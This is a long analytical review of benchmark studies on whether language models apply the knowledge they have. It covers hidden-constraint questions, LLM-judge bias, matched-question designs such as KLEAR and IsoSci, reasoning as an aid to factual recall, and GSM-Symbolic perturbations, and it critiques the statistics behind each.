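If models have the fact and don't apply it, a better prompt might help, and Jo's first study seems to show that one does. Jo compared several sets of instructions for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 20 runs of the car-wash question for each:

| Instructions | Chose driving |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Act as an expert advisor | 0% |
| The same, plus facts about the user, including where the car is parked | 30% |
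| Expert advisor, plus a framework for reasoning | 85% |
| All of the above, plus further background | 100% |

The framework, borrowed from job-interview training, requires the model to set out the situation, task, action and result in order. In all 17 correct runs, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three wrong runs, it described the task mainly as getting the person there. This suggests the framework helps because a model that has already written that the car needs to move is more likely to recommend driving.

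Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, then tested the framework on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, it worked in all 100 runs. Inside the prompt of a working interview-coaching product, which was more than 60 lines long, it worked in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. In one example, the model first recommended walking, then worked through the steps, concluded that the car had to be there and recommended driving. The second study didn't include any runs of Sonnet 4.6 without the framework, so it can't show how much of the perfect score came from the framework rather than the newer model.

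Both studies use only one question, and the correct answer is to drive, so a prompt that made the model recommend driving for every trip would score just as well. Nobody tested Sonnet on the gift card question with the same instructions.

CORE-100 tested three prompts with four models on both halves of its pairs, for a total of twelve comparisons, all planned in advance. The prompts were instructions to think step by step, to list the conditions that the goal requires, or to break the goal into steps and resources. Six of the twelve estimates were negative, meaning that the prompt seemed to reduce selectivity.

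Among twelve comparisons, one or two could easily look significant by luck, so the researchers used Holm's correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next smallest by 11, and so on. Only one result stayed below the usual threshold of 0.05. Breaking down the goal raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, with a p-value of 0.0032 before correction and 0.038 after. The same prompt made GPT-OSS-120B worse, but that result's p-value rose from 0.0102 to 0.11 after correction.

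Listing the conditions hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy on active questions but increased over-application by almost five points, which an unpaired test would have missed. A fourth prompt, excluded from the main comparison because it reveals too much of the test's design, instructed the model to imagine that the most obvious resource or place was unavailable. R1 then chose the cautious option far more often when nothing required it, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. R1's score on active questions alone would have looked the same as before.

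On HOB, however, listing the conditions looked like a success. The share of all prompts that GPT-5.4 got right ten times out of ten rose from 65.8% to 74.8%, with gains both with and without the constraint. Llama 4 Scout's total rose as well, from 51.2% to 57.8%, but its results with the constraint got worse:

| Llama 4 Scout on HOB | Without the prompt | With the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint active | 66.9% | 57.0% |
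| Constraint removed | 28.4% | 58.2% |

HOB and CORE-100 gave conflicting results for GPT-5.4. They use different pairs, answer formats and scoring, and the researchers could not say which difference explains the conflict. The CORE-100 result deserves more weight because its pairs are better controlled, but it covers only one wording of each prompt on four models, so another prompt might still work.

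### When the grader knows the trick

A simple program can grade CORE-100 because the model has to pick one of two options. Tests with free-form answers usually rely on another language model as the judge. The researchers had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers under two sets of instructions. Under the set that included only the question, the right answer and the model's reply, GPT-5.4 gave the same grades as the program every time.

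In the other version, the instructions also described the scenario's constraint, even for questions from which it had been removed. GPT-5.4 still graded all 360 answers to the other questions correctly. Of the 120 answers to questions without the constraint, 96 were right, but it marked 95 of those wrong. A judge told that a drive-through requires a vehicle will mark walking wrong even when no vehicle is needed. Anyone relying on this judge would have concluded that the models almost always over-apply constraints, when most of the apparent over-application came from the judge's errors.

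HOB's judge did not receive this misleading description, since its instructions stated when the constraint had been removed. Its grades were still less reliable for questions without the constraint. Two people who regraded a sample agreed with it on 87% and 75% of the answers to those questions, and on 89% to 97% of the rest. This is another reason to treat HOB's figures for over-application as rough.

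### Impossible plans and newer models

The newest models with detailed results on hidden constraints are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tested them and ten others on SaliTrap, a set of 1,145 requests for help with a plan that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, filling a battery-electric car at a gas station, or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The requests include an average of about six prices, distances or times each, which could prompt the model to start calculating.

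A model passes if it identifies the problem and declines to work out the plan. Opus 4.7 passed on 54.8% of the items, GPT-5.5 on 45.5%, and eight of the twelve models on fewer than 30%. These figures do not estimate how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues kept items that strong models failed and rewrote those that were too easy for them. The scoring is also strict, because an answer that identifies the problem but carries on with the plan counts as a failure, even though a user who read the warning might not be misled. GLM-5.1 did this in 44% of its answers.

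DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best model on CORE-100, passed only 14.4% of SaliTrap items and ranked tenth of twelve. The question format may contribute to this contrast, because a choice between two actions may lead a model to compare them, while a request for a budget or timetable may lead it to simply produce one. The selection of items and the different scoring could also explain much of the contrast. In either case, a high score on one kind of hidden-constraint question is poor evidence of how well a model will do on another.

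Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the relevant knowledge but that the task's framing suppresses it. To test this, they took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on anyway, and asked about the underlying fact without the surrounding task. Every model answered more than 90% of these questions correctly. But the models had already shown that they knew the fact by noticing the problem the first time. Asking about the cases in which a model never noticed the problem would have been a stronger test, but the experiment left those out.

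*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2026) has better evidence that models don't always use what they know, from questions such as whether the Danube or the Nile is longer. Models often chose an answer that contradicted their own numerical knowledge. Their choices were influenced by which name was better known, which came first and which words tend to occur together. For smaller models, a simple statistical formula based only on these cues predicted the choices better than the models' own figures did. Larger models, with 32 billion parameters, relied on their numerical knowledge more selectively.

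Wu and colleagues also report that adding a single instruction, such as to check first whether the plan is feasible, substantially raised the pass rate of the two models they tried it on. But every item in SaliTrap is a trap, so a model that objected to every request would score 100%. A fair test of the instruction would also need matching feasible requests, such as carrying the water in a jug, to see whether the model still helps.

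## Matched questions: holding knowledge fixed or holding reasoning fixed

Questions about car washes depend on facts that almost every model has, so a wrong answer usually means the model failed to use what it knew. Exam questions in medicine or law are harder to interpret, because the model may never have learned the fact. In 2026, two groups used matched questions to try to separate missing knowledge from failure to use it. KLEAR, from November, keeps the required knowledge the same and makes it harder to apply. IsoSci, from July, keeps the solution procedure the same and changes the science. Both groups wanted to improve on the simpler method of sorting existing questions by type.

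### Sorting existing questions

In *Disentangling Knowledge and Reasoning in Medical Large Language Models*, Thapa, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted 12,609 questions from 11 biomedical benchmarks into knowledge questions and reasoning questions. One knowledge question asks which element causes a certain kind of poisoning in livestock. One reasoning question describes a mechanic who becomes short of breath while repairing a neighbor's tractor, lists his symptoms and asks for the best treatment.

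A small language model sorted the questions after being trained on examples labelled by medical experts. It classed 32.8% as needing multi-step reasoning. On 100 held-out questions, split evenly between the two types, its labels matched the experts' 81% of the time. Another expert's labels matched theirs 79% of the time, so the boundary between the types is partly a matter of opinion. A rule based only on the number of words in the question matched the experts' labels 72% of the time.

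Every model did worse on the reasoning questions. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 64.3% on them and 75.3% on the knowledge questions. These scores alone don't establish that R1 reasons less well than it recalls facts, because the two groups of questions draw on different benchmarks in different proportions. Of the questions in MedBullets, a set of clinical cases, 97.7% went into the reasoning group, compared with 4.2% of those in PubMedQA, which is based on research papers. MedXpertQA, a particularly hard benchmark, supplied 40% of the reasoning questions but only 9% of the knowledge questions. Even on knowledge questions, R1 scored only 37.5% in MedXpertQA, compared with 93.2% in MedQA.

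Based on the paper's figures for each benchmark, roughly nine of the 11 points between the two groups reflect which benchmarks the questions came from. If R1 had been exactly as good at reasoning questions as at knowledge questions within every benchmark, it would still have scored only about 66% on reasoning questions overall, because so many of them come from MedXpertQA. It actually scored 64.3%. The estimate is rough because some benchmarks have very few knowledge questions. The same problem affects any comparison between knowledge benchmarks and reasoning benchmarks, including the one Wang and colleagues made with probes.

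### Four levels of application

The researchers behind *KLEAR* first sorted 7,340 multiple-choice questions from three Korean benchmarks. They rated how much application each question demands on a scale from A0 to A3:

| Level | What the question requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Recalling a fact that is itself the answer | How many justices sit on Korea's Constitutional Court? |
| A1 | Applying a rule to a case that plainly matches it | Who decides custody if divorcing parents can't agree? |
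| A2 | Judging whether a case meets a condition that the question doesn't state | How can someone with a large amount of savings protect all of it? |
| A3 | Choosing between rules that could each cover the case | Which policy fits a text that says a king's main duty is to choose a chancellor? |

In the A2 example, deposit insurance covers savings up to a limit at each bank. Neither the rule nor the limit appears in the question, so the model has to work out that a large sum exceeds the limit and that spreading the money over several banks would help. In the A3 example, two historical systems of government both concern the relation between king and ministers, but one strengthened the king and the other strengthened his ministers.

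GPT-5.4 assigned the levels and put 61.1% of the questions at A0, which requires only recall. On a sample of 60 questions, its levels matched those of two human annotators 69% of the time on average, while the annotators matched each other 57% of the time. The exact share of A0 questions is therefore uncertain, but a large part of these exams evidently tests little besides memory.

Questions at a higher level are sometimes easier. Three Korean models averaged 74.5% on the A0 questions and 88.5% on the A1 questions, probably because many A0 questions test recall of obscure facts. Differences in subject matter also make the levels hard to compare, since 72.8% of the A3 questions come from a single set of professional licensing exams. The researchers needed questions at different levels about the same facts to find out how much difficulty application adds.

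### Building questions on the same facts

The process began with 243 existing questions, called seeds, at level A1 or A2. For each seed, GPT-5.5 wrote an anchor bundle, a closed list of the knowledge the question relies on. The bundle contains the relevant facts and rules, including those behind the wrong options, and notes on how they relate and what the bundle leaves out. GPT-5.5 then wrote new, higher-level questions that could rely only on knowledge in the bundle.

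In one seed, an investigator looks for traces of fuel in fire debris by hanging charcoal above it in a closed container, and the model has to identify the method. The answer is adsorption, because the fuel vapour sticks to the charcoal. The A2 version describes the charcoal only as small black granules of carbon in a metal mesh, so the model has to infer what they do. The A3 version adds details that suggest the wrong options. The container stands in a hot water bath, which suggests steam distillation, and the investigator later puts the charcoal in a solvent, which suggests solvent extraction. Both new versions keep the seed's answer and options.

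When the researchers told GPT-5.5 to keep to the seed's knowledge but gave it no bundle, 20.4% of its questions needed outside knowledge, compared with 1.9% when it had a bundle.

Each new question then had to pass three checks. GPT-5.5 audited it against eleven criteria, such as having only one correct answer and not giving away the knowledge it was meant to test. GPT-5-nano, a much weaker model, had to get it wrong. Finally, human annotators judged whether it read naturally, stayed within the bundle and had the intended structure. GPT-5.5 wrote 1,964 candidates, and 623 passed the automated checks, some after a revision. The annotators had time to review 301 of these, and 287 were included in the test, 78 at A2 and 209 at A3.

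### More application, more application failures

Thirty of the seeds, all at A1, have new questions at both A2 and A3, so the test covers the same facts at all three levels. GPT-5.4 classified the errors of the three Korean models on these questions. Application failures, in which a model has the relevant knowledge but misapplies it, rose from 37.3% of the errors at A1 to 60.0% at A2 and 76.9% at A3.

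These are percentages of errors, not of answers. The counts behind them can be worked out from the published percentages:

| Level | Answers | Wrong | Application failures | Knowledge failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (seeds) | 90 | 67 | 25 | 28 |
| A3 | 129 | 91 | 70 | 13 |

Application failures rose from 28% of all answers to 54%, so the increase isn't just a side effect of using percentages of errors. But knowledge failures fell from 31% to 10%, which shouldn't happen if the questions need the same knowledge, because a model that doesn't know how adsorption works at A1 won't know it at A3 either.

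The choice of seeds probably explains much of this fall. Nearly all the seeds were questions that at least two of the three Korean models had already got wrong. An A1 question takes little application, so a model that misses one has often recalled a fact incorrectly. By choosing missed questions, the researchers collected many such errors, including some slips that would not happen again on a new question. The same effect appears in the scores of K-EXAONE, one of the three models, which got 39.7% of the A1 seeds right but 50.0% of the A2 questions, which were supposed to be harder. A1 and A3 questions therefore differ both in how much application they require and in how they were chosen.

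The screening kept only questions that GPT-5-nano, a weak model, failed. This favors questions that require careful application, but also questions with obscure facts, confusing wording or wrong official answers. The screening also removed a larger share of the A2 candidates than of the A3 candidates, so the remaining A2 questions may be unusually hard for their level. This would make the difference between A2 and A3 look smaller than it is.

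That difference is modest. On the 30 complete series, none of the eight models tested did better at A3 than at A2, but only one of the gaps was statistically significant (p = 0.019), and its p-value would rise to 0.15 under the Holm correction for eight comparisons. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3% at both levels.

### Supplying the knowledge

A more direct way to find out whether a model lacks knowledge is to put the knowledge in the prompt. The researchers gave the models three facts from the anchor bundle. In a further condition, they added statements about how the facts apply. GPT-5.4 wrote this material from the bundle without seeing the questions, so every question built on the same seed came with the same text. The following results are for four of the models on the A3 questions:

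| Model | Question only | With the facts | With the facts and how they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open | 28.2% | 62.7% | 77.0% |
| K-EXAONE | 45.5% | 75.6% | 87.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.8% | 89.5% | 94.3% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.3% | 94.3% | 97.1% |

With the facts supplied, seven of the eight models scored between 62.7% and 94.3% at A3, and between 83.3% and 100% at A2. The eighth, Aya Expanse, an older model without a reasoning mode, scored 36.8% at A3 and often gave no usable answer. More errors remained at A3 than at A2, as expected if choosing between rules is a separate difficulty. This comparison is better evidence than the classified errors because it doesn't rely on another model to identify what went wrong.

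It also casts doubt on that classification. The three Korean models made 395 errors at A3 without help and 203 with the facts supplied, a reduction of 192. GPT-5.4 had classified only 77 of the 395 (19.5%) as knowledge failures, so supplying the facts must also have corrected at least 115 errors of other kinds. Similarly, on the original exam questions, supplying the knowledge had corrected 85% to 91% of the errors in which a model had recalled a fact incorrectly, and 76% to 79% of those in which it had stated the right rule but misjudged when it applies.

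Putting facts in a prompt can fill a gap in a model's memory, but it also shows the model which facts matter. This helps a model that knows the facts but wouldn't have considered them, as the reminder about the character's beliefs did in SimpleToM. An improvement after supplying knowledge is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked it, while an error that persists is stronger evidence that the model has trouble applying it.

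Even then, the answer depends on what counts as knowledge. A.X K1, another of the Korean models, first answered the A3 question about fire debris with the headspace method, which analyses the air above the debris. Given definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It chose adsorption only after the prompt added that the method depends on how the fuel is captured, not where, and that capture on charcoal counts as adsorption even if a solvent is used later. *KLEAR* treats this last information as application, but a chemist might call it another fact about how the field names its methods. Many A3 questions raise the same problem, because choosing between two rules usually requires a further rule about which one takes priority.

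The quality of the questions also matters for the strongest models, because they make few errors. GPT-6.1 Sol missed only 12 of the 209 A3 questions when given the facts, and some of those 12 may be mistakes in the test. Annotators found defects in 16% of the questions that had passed every automated check. They may have missed others, since they were native speakers who check data professionally, not experts in law or fire investigation.

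### IsoSci: the same procedure in another science

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) took the opposite approach, using 144 pairs of short problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in a pair should need the same steps but different knowledge. If a model solves only one, the researchers attribute the difference to knowledge.

In their main example, the physics problem asks for the pressure of 2.0 moles of gas at 300 kelvin in a volume of 49.2 litres. The chemistry problem asks for the pH of a weak acid with a concentration of 0.10 and an acid constant of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. In each, one recalls a formula, puts in the numbers and calculates:

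pressure = *nRT* / *V* = 2.0 × 0.0821 × 300 / 49.2 ≈ 1.0 atmosphere

pH = −log₁₀ √(*K*ₐ*C*) = −log₁₀ √(0.000018 × 0.10) ≈ 2.87

The procedures are the same at this level of description, but the gas problem needs only multiplication and division, while the acid problem also needs a square root and a logarithm. A model that knows both formulas but gets the logarithm wrong would solve only the gas problem, and the test would count that error as a lack of knowledge.

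Other examples in the paper have similar problems. One pair asks how fast water flows after a pipe widens and how strongly a gas flows through a membrane after its area increases. The pipe problem gives diameters, which have to be squared, while the membrane problem gives the areas directly. The two problems also require nearly the same knowledge, since both depend on the total flow staying constant.

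Another pair asks for the probability that a sample average falls within a certain range. The physics version is about oxygen intake and the chemistry version about salt solutions, but no knowledge of either is necessary, only the same statistics. The paper gives 0.6247 as the answer to both. That is right for oxygen intake, but the answer for the salt solution should be about 0.88:

standard error = 0.042 / √36 = 0.007

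probability of a value between −2 and +1.29 standard errors ≈ 0.88

If the test uses this answer, it marks a correct solution wrong.

Language models wrote one problem in each pair and judged whether the two matched. Two annotators with PhDs checked 50 candidate pairs. Among the pairs that the models had accepted and both annotators gave the same verdict on, the annotators judged 94% sound. The examples suggest that the annotators' standards allowed fairly loose matches.

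### Counting one-sided gains

Abdaljalil and colleagues used the pairs to find out why reasoning models do better on some science problems. They compared five reasoning models with standard ones. In two of the comparisons, it was the same model with its reasoning mode on and off. A gain is a problem that the reasoning model solves and the standard one doesn't. Better reasoning, they argue, should help with both problems in a pair because the steps are the same, so a gain on only one of them must come from knowledge. Their knowledge-dependence ratio is:

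ratio = pairs with a gain on one problem only / pairs with any gain

| Comparison | Gain on one problem | Gain on both | Gains on both expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on and off | 17 | 2 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, reasoning on and off | 8 | 0 | less than 0.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | 0.7 |
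| Total | 63 | 6 | 1.9 |

The ratio is 63 out of 69, or 91.3%. The paper concludes that, on short problems like these, reasoning mode mostly helps models retrieve knowledge and does little for the procedure.

The ratio can't support this conclusion, because it would be high even if knowledge played no part. Suppose a standard model knows every formula but has an independent 10% chance of making a careless mistake on each problem, and the reasoning model corrects every mistake. The chance of a mistake on exactly one problem in a pair is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the chance of a mistake on both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. About 95% of the gains (0.18 out of 0.19) are then one-sided, although all of them come from more careful reasoning. Even if the chance of a mistake on each problem were 50%, two-thirds of the gains would be one-sided.

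The last column of the table gives the number of pairs in which both problems would improve by chance if gains on the two were unrelated. The total across the five comparisons is about two, and the researchers found six. Paired problems therefore improved together somewhat more often than expected, which suggests, if anything, some shared benefit from reasoning. However, the numbers are very small, and two problems can improve together simply because they have the same format or are equally hard. A fair comparison would pair each problem with an unrelated one of similar difficulty and format, then compare the ratios.

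The paper acknowledges that its ratio of 91% is an upper bound on the share of the gain that depends on knowledge, since better reasoning may help only with the harder problem in a pair. This bound does not rule out a true share of zero.

The two comparisons that used the same model also had no overall improvement to explain. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3-32B solved 21 problems it had missed before and missed 20 it had solved. Gemini 2.0 Flash had eight gains and nine losses. Changes that cancel out like this are probably mostly noise, which will usually affect only one problem in a pair.

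### The puzzling score of o3-mini

On IsoSci, o3-mini scored 36.8%, while GPT-4o-mini, a standard model, scored 61.5%. But o3-mini scored 19.2 points higher than GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Abdaljalil and colleagues suggest that o3-mini is less efficient at retrieving knowledge.

Missing answers can explain only a small part of o3-mini's deficit on IsoSci. Across the whole study, 23.1% of requests returned nothing usable, most often because the reply had reached the length limit, but only 12 of o3-mini's 288 replies on IsoSci were unusable. If all 12 had been correct, its score would have been 41.0%, still more than 20 points behind.

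Missing answers did greatly affect Qwen3-32B, which gave no usable reply to 88 problems with reasoning on and 86 with it off. If we count only problems with valid replies in both modes, its accuracy rises from 37% to 54%. But missing answers made little difference to the ratio. For the three main comparisons, it was 94% on valid replies and 95% on all replies.

The grading program may also have misread o3-mini's answers. It searches each reply for certain phrases and, if it finds none, takes the last number. On multiple-choice physics questions from MMLU, o3-mini scored 43.6% and GPT-4o-mini scored 71.6%, but on the much harder physics questions in GPQA, o3-mini scored 65.1% and GPT-4o-mini scored 44.2%. A model that couldn't retrieve basic physics would be unlikely to do so well on advanced physics. The researchers estimate that grading errors affect fewer than 3% of cases. If that is right,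 misread answers aren't the main cause, and the result remains unexplained. The two models also had different training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Reasoning as an aid to recall

Studies of simple factual questions give much better support to the idea that reasoning helps models retrieve facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B on trivia. The model answered 45.2% of the questions correctly when it had to answer at once and 60.1% when it could reason first. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by another percentage point. Further training that rewarded correct trivia answers raised accuracy to 70.0%, but the reasoning did not look noticeably better. In many of the newly correct cases, the model simply stated the answer earlier.

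A question like "What year was Mary Engle Pennington inducted into the National Inventors Hall of Fame?" offers nothing to work out, so it isn't obvious why reasoning should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two mechanisms that explain why it does in Gemini 2.5 Flash. To test whether extra computation alone helped, they replaced the model's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was equally long. Compared with no reasoning, this filler raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a set of difficult factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on a set of simpler ones. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length mattered, although beyond a certain point more filler made the results worse.

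Filler never matched real reasoning when the model had many attempts at each question, so the content of the reasoning also helped. The researchers extracted the facts mentioned in the reasoning, removed any that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with its reasoning mode off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. In one example, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal when answering directly, but it could after a list of the first nine.

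Recalling related facts can lead a model to a wrong answer when it gets those facts wrong. On the difficult questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. This is partly because harder questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

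They also found no evidence that reasoning helped more with questions labelled as complex than with simple ones, although the complex group was small. Similarly, Thapa and colleagues found that step-by-step prompting raised Llama-3.1-8B's score by 8.5 points on the knowledge questions, which they had classed as tests of memory, but by only 4.7 on the reasoning questions. They nonetheless present this as an improvement in reasoning ability.

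### Facts that a model has but can't reach

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models have stored a fact but can't recall it. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club. A fact counted as stored if the model, without reasoning, could supply the missing part from the preceding text in the article. It counted as known only if the model could answer four questions about it. For the Oasis fact, two were about where the band played its first show and two were about which band played its first show at the Boardwalk.

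GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but they failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts without reasoning and 11% or 12% with it. Reasoning helped the models built for it recover 40% to 65% of the stored facts they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they hadn't stored. If the models had been working out the answers from other knowledge, whether they had stored a fact should have mattered less, although a model that lacks one fact may also lack the related facts it would need.

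The scoring exaggerates the gap between storage and recall. A model had to pass only one of two tests for a fact to count as stored, but had to answer all four questions correctly for it to count as known. A model with an independent 90% chance of success on each test and question would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. The scoring can't explain the whole gap, because GPT-5 also had trouble with each kind of question on its own. Among the facts it had stored, it could answer 82.9% of the questions in the usual direction and 74% of those in reverse.

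The results for reversed questions give a new explanation of the reversal curse. With multiple-choice options, models did about as well on reversed questions as on direct ones, or better, so they must have learned the connection in both directions. They did worse on reversed questions only when they had to produce the answer themselves. Reasoning reduced GPT-5's gap from nine points to two.

This makes it harder to divide questions into tests of knowledge and tests of reasoning. A person who remembers the answer to a level A0 question doesn't need to infer anything, but a model may need a long series of steps to reach it. Unlike the steps in a proof, these steps don't have to imply the answer. Listing nine Nepalese kings can help a model recall the tenth, even though the nine names don't imply his, and in some cases meaningless filler helps too. A gain from reasoning mode is therefore not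 evidence that a question requires inference, and a model that gets a recall question wrong may still have learned the fact.

Combining the two approaches to matched questions could address this. *KLEAR* supplied the knowledge but never compared the same model with reasoning on and off, while Abdaljalil and colleagues made that comparison without supplying the knowledge. If reasoning helps a model find the pH of a weak acid only when the formula is missing from the prompt, it is probably helping the model remember the formula. If it helps just as much when the prompt includes the formula, it must be helping with the calculation.

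## Familiar problems with changed numbers, changed rules or no precedent

A model may solve a problem correctly because of contamination in its training text. *Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes two forms. In test-data contamination, the training text contains the test questions or near-copies of them. In task contamination, it contains many other questions of the same type. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason through a fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by following a familiar pattern.

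Changing the details of a known problem protects against the first form. Protecting against the second requires changing the rules or inventing a new kind of problem. But the more a new version differs from the original, the more likely it is to be harder for other reasons, so a lower score doesn't always mean the model was relying on memory.

### Contrast sets

Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, proposed that test designers also edit some of their questions by hand, making small changes that usually change the right answer. The edited versions of one question form a contrast set. In one original question, the model sees two photographs and has to judge the statement that two similar chow dogs are face to face in one of them. The statement is true, but replacing "chow dogs" with "cats" or "two" with "three" makes it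 false.

The main purpose of the edits was to expose shortcuts. In SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. In DROP, a reading test, the most common answer to "How many" questions is 2. A model that learns these patterns from the training questions will also do well on the test questions, because the same people wrote both. The edits leave most of the wording alone, so a model that relies on a shortcut or a memorised answer will often give the same answer to both versions.

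A model is consistent on a contrast set only if it answers every version of the question correctly. Gardner and colleagues made contrast sets for ten existing tests, and performance fell by as much as 25%. For many of the tests, writing around 1,000 edited questions took about a week of one person's work. The team wrote the edits without checking which ones models failed, to avoid collecting errors specific to one model. Contrast sets can reveal failures, but passing one doesn't confirm an ability, because nobody can write every possible edit.

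### School mathematics from templates

GSM8K is a popular collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its test problems into templates with gaps for names and numbers. They filled each template 50 times to make 50 tests of 100 problems, with the same solution steps as the originals. They also made harder versions with extra clauses, and versions with a clause that doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, and the table shows the 2024 results for five of them.

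| Model | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3-mini | 85% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in a problem lowered scores more than changing the names did. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data rather than reasoning formally.

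The added clauses are weak evidence for this because they make the problems harder for anyone. One problem asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call at $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 after that. The answer is $31. The first added clause lowers the price again after 25 minutes, making the answer $24, and the second gives a 25% discount on bills over $10, making it $18. Mirzadeh and colleagues note that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses. Gemma2-9b-it, for example, lost 14% of its correct answers with the first clause and 39% of the remainder with the second. A constant risk of error per step would not produce this pattern if each clause added one step. But the discount requires both a comparison and a calculation, and the researchers acknowledge that one clause is not always one step.

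### Was there a drop at all?

The scores also varied between the 50 tests, which Mirzadeh and colleagues found striking. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a statistical critique, replies that such variation is normal. If a model has a 79% chance of solving each problem, its scores on tests of 100 problems will have a standard deviation of about four points by luck alone:

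√(0.79 × 0.21 / 100) ≈ 0.041

Gemma2-9b-it's scores had a standard deviation of only three points.

The critique then compared each model's score on the original problems with its average on the new ones. For 21 of the 25 models, the difference was not statistically significant. Three did significantly worse on the new problems and one, Llama3-8b, did significantly better. Two of these four results, those for Llama3-8b and Gemma-7b, look like mistakes in the published table. Each model has the same average score and standard deviation on the new problems as its instruction-tuned version, although the two versions' scores on the original problems are very different.

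However, the test could easily have missed real drops. A score of 85% on 100 original problems has a margin of error of about seven points either way, so a true drop of five points would usually not be statistically significant. Across seven model families taken together, the critique found weak evidence of a general decline (p = 0.047 or 0.078, depending on which model represented each family). Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in an appendix that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but defend different assumptions.

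Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), reran 20 of the open models and used a statistical model that accounts for how hard each template is. Eight models showed a significant change, but Gemma-7b did not. They also found that the new problems contain larger numbers than the originals. In one original problem, a child has 62 toys, but the template for it, which Mirzadeh and colleagues published as an illustration, only allows totals between 100 and 500. Długosz and colleagues estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points through addition errors alone. Its actual drop across all templates was 5.9 points.

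When Długosz and colleagues took the size of the numbers into account, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight models. They also tried four other prompt formats, and Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program and have a computer do the arithmetic. This suggests that Phi-2 set up the problems correctly but calculated badly. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models for which they found no explanation other than patterns learned in training. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, and none is recent.

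To test whether scores fall on changed numbers because models remember GSM8K or because the new problems are harder, researchers could use a control group of similar problems written after a model's training ended. They would make templates from both sets and change the numbers. Memory of GSM8K would probably be the cause if only the GSM8K scores fell, but it could not be if scores fell equally on both sets.

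### The small kiwis

The irrelevant clauses had a much larger effect, which was significant for every model. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Llama3-8B did no better overall when each prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant clause.

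The models may have assumed that the clause was there for a reason. People usually mention things because they matter, and almost every number in a school problem does. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a LessWrong post, tested this explanation on GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released their problems with irrelevant clauses, so the post used new clauses written by Opus 4.6. On all 945 problems, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and only 117 problems passed. On those, scores fell by no more than two points.

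The test used the version of GPT-4o that was available when the original paper came out, so the model's recovery can't be due to progress since 2024. Either the original clauses were often ambiguous too, or the 117 remaining problems were unusually easy. The second is a serious possibility because the audit removed some clauses that a careful reader would ignore, such as "though last month they were on sale for €12 each". A language model used as an auditor is likely to reject the clauses that mislead language models, which would leave the ones they handle well. A second model, used as a check, kept 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the drops were still not statistically significant. Nobody asked people to solve the problems, which would have been the best way to find out which clauses are misleading.

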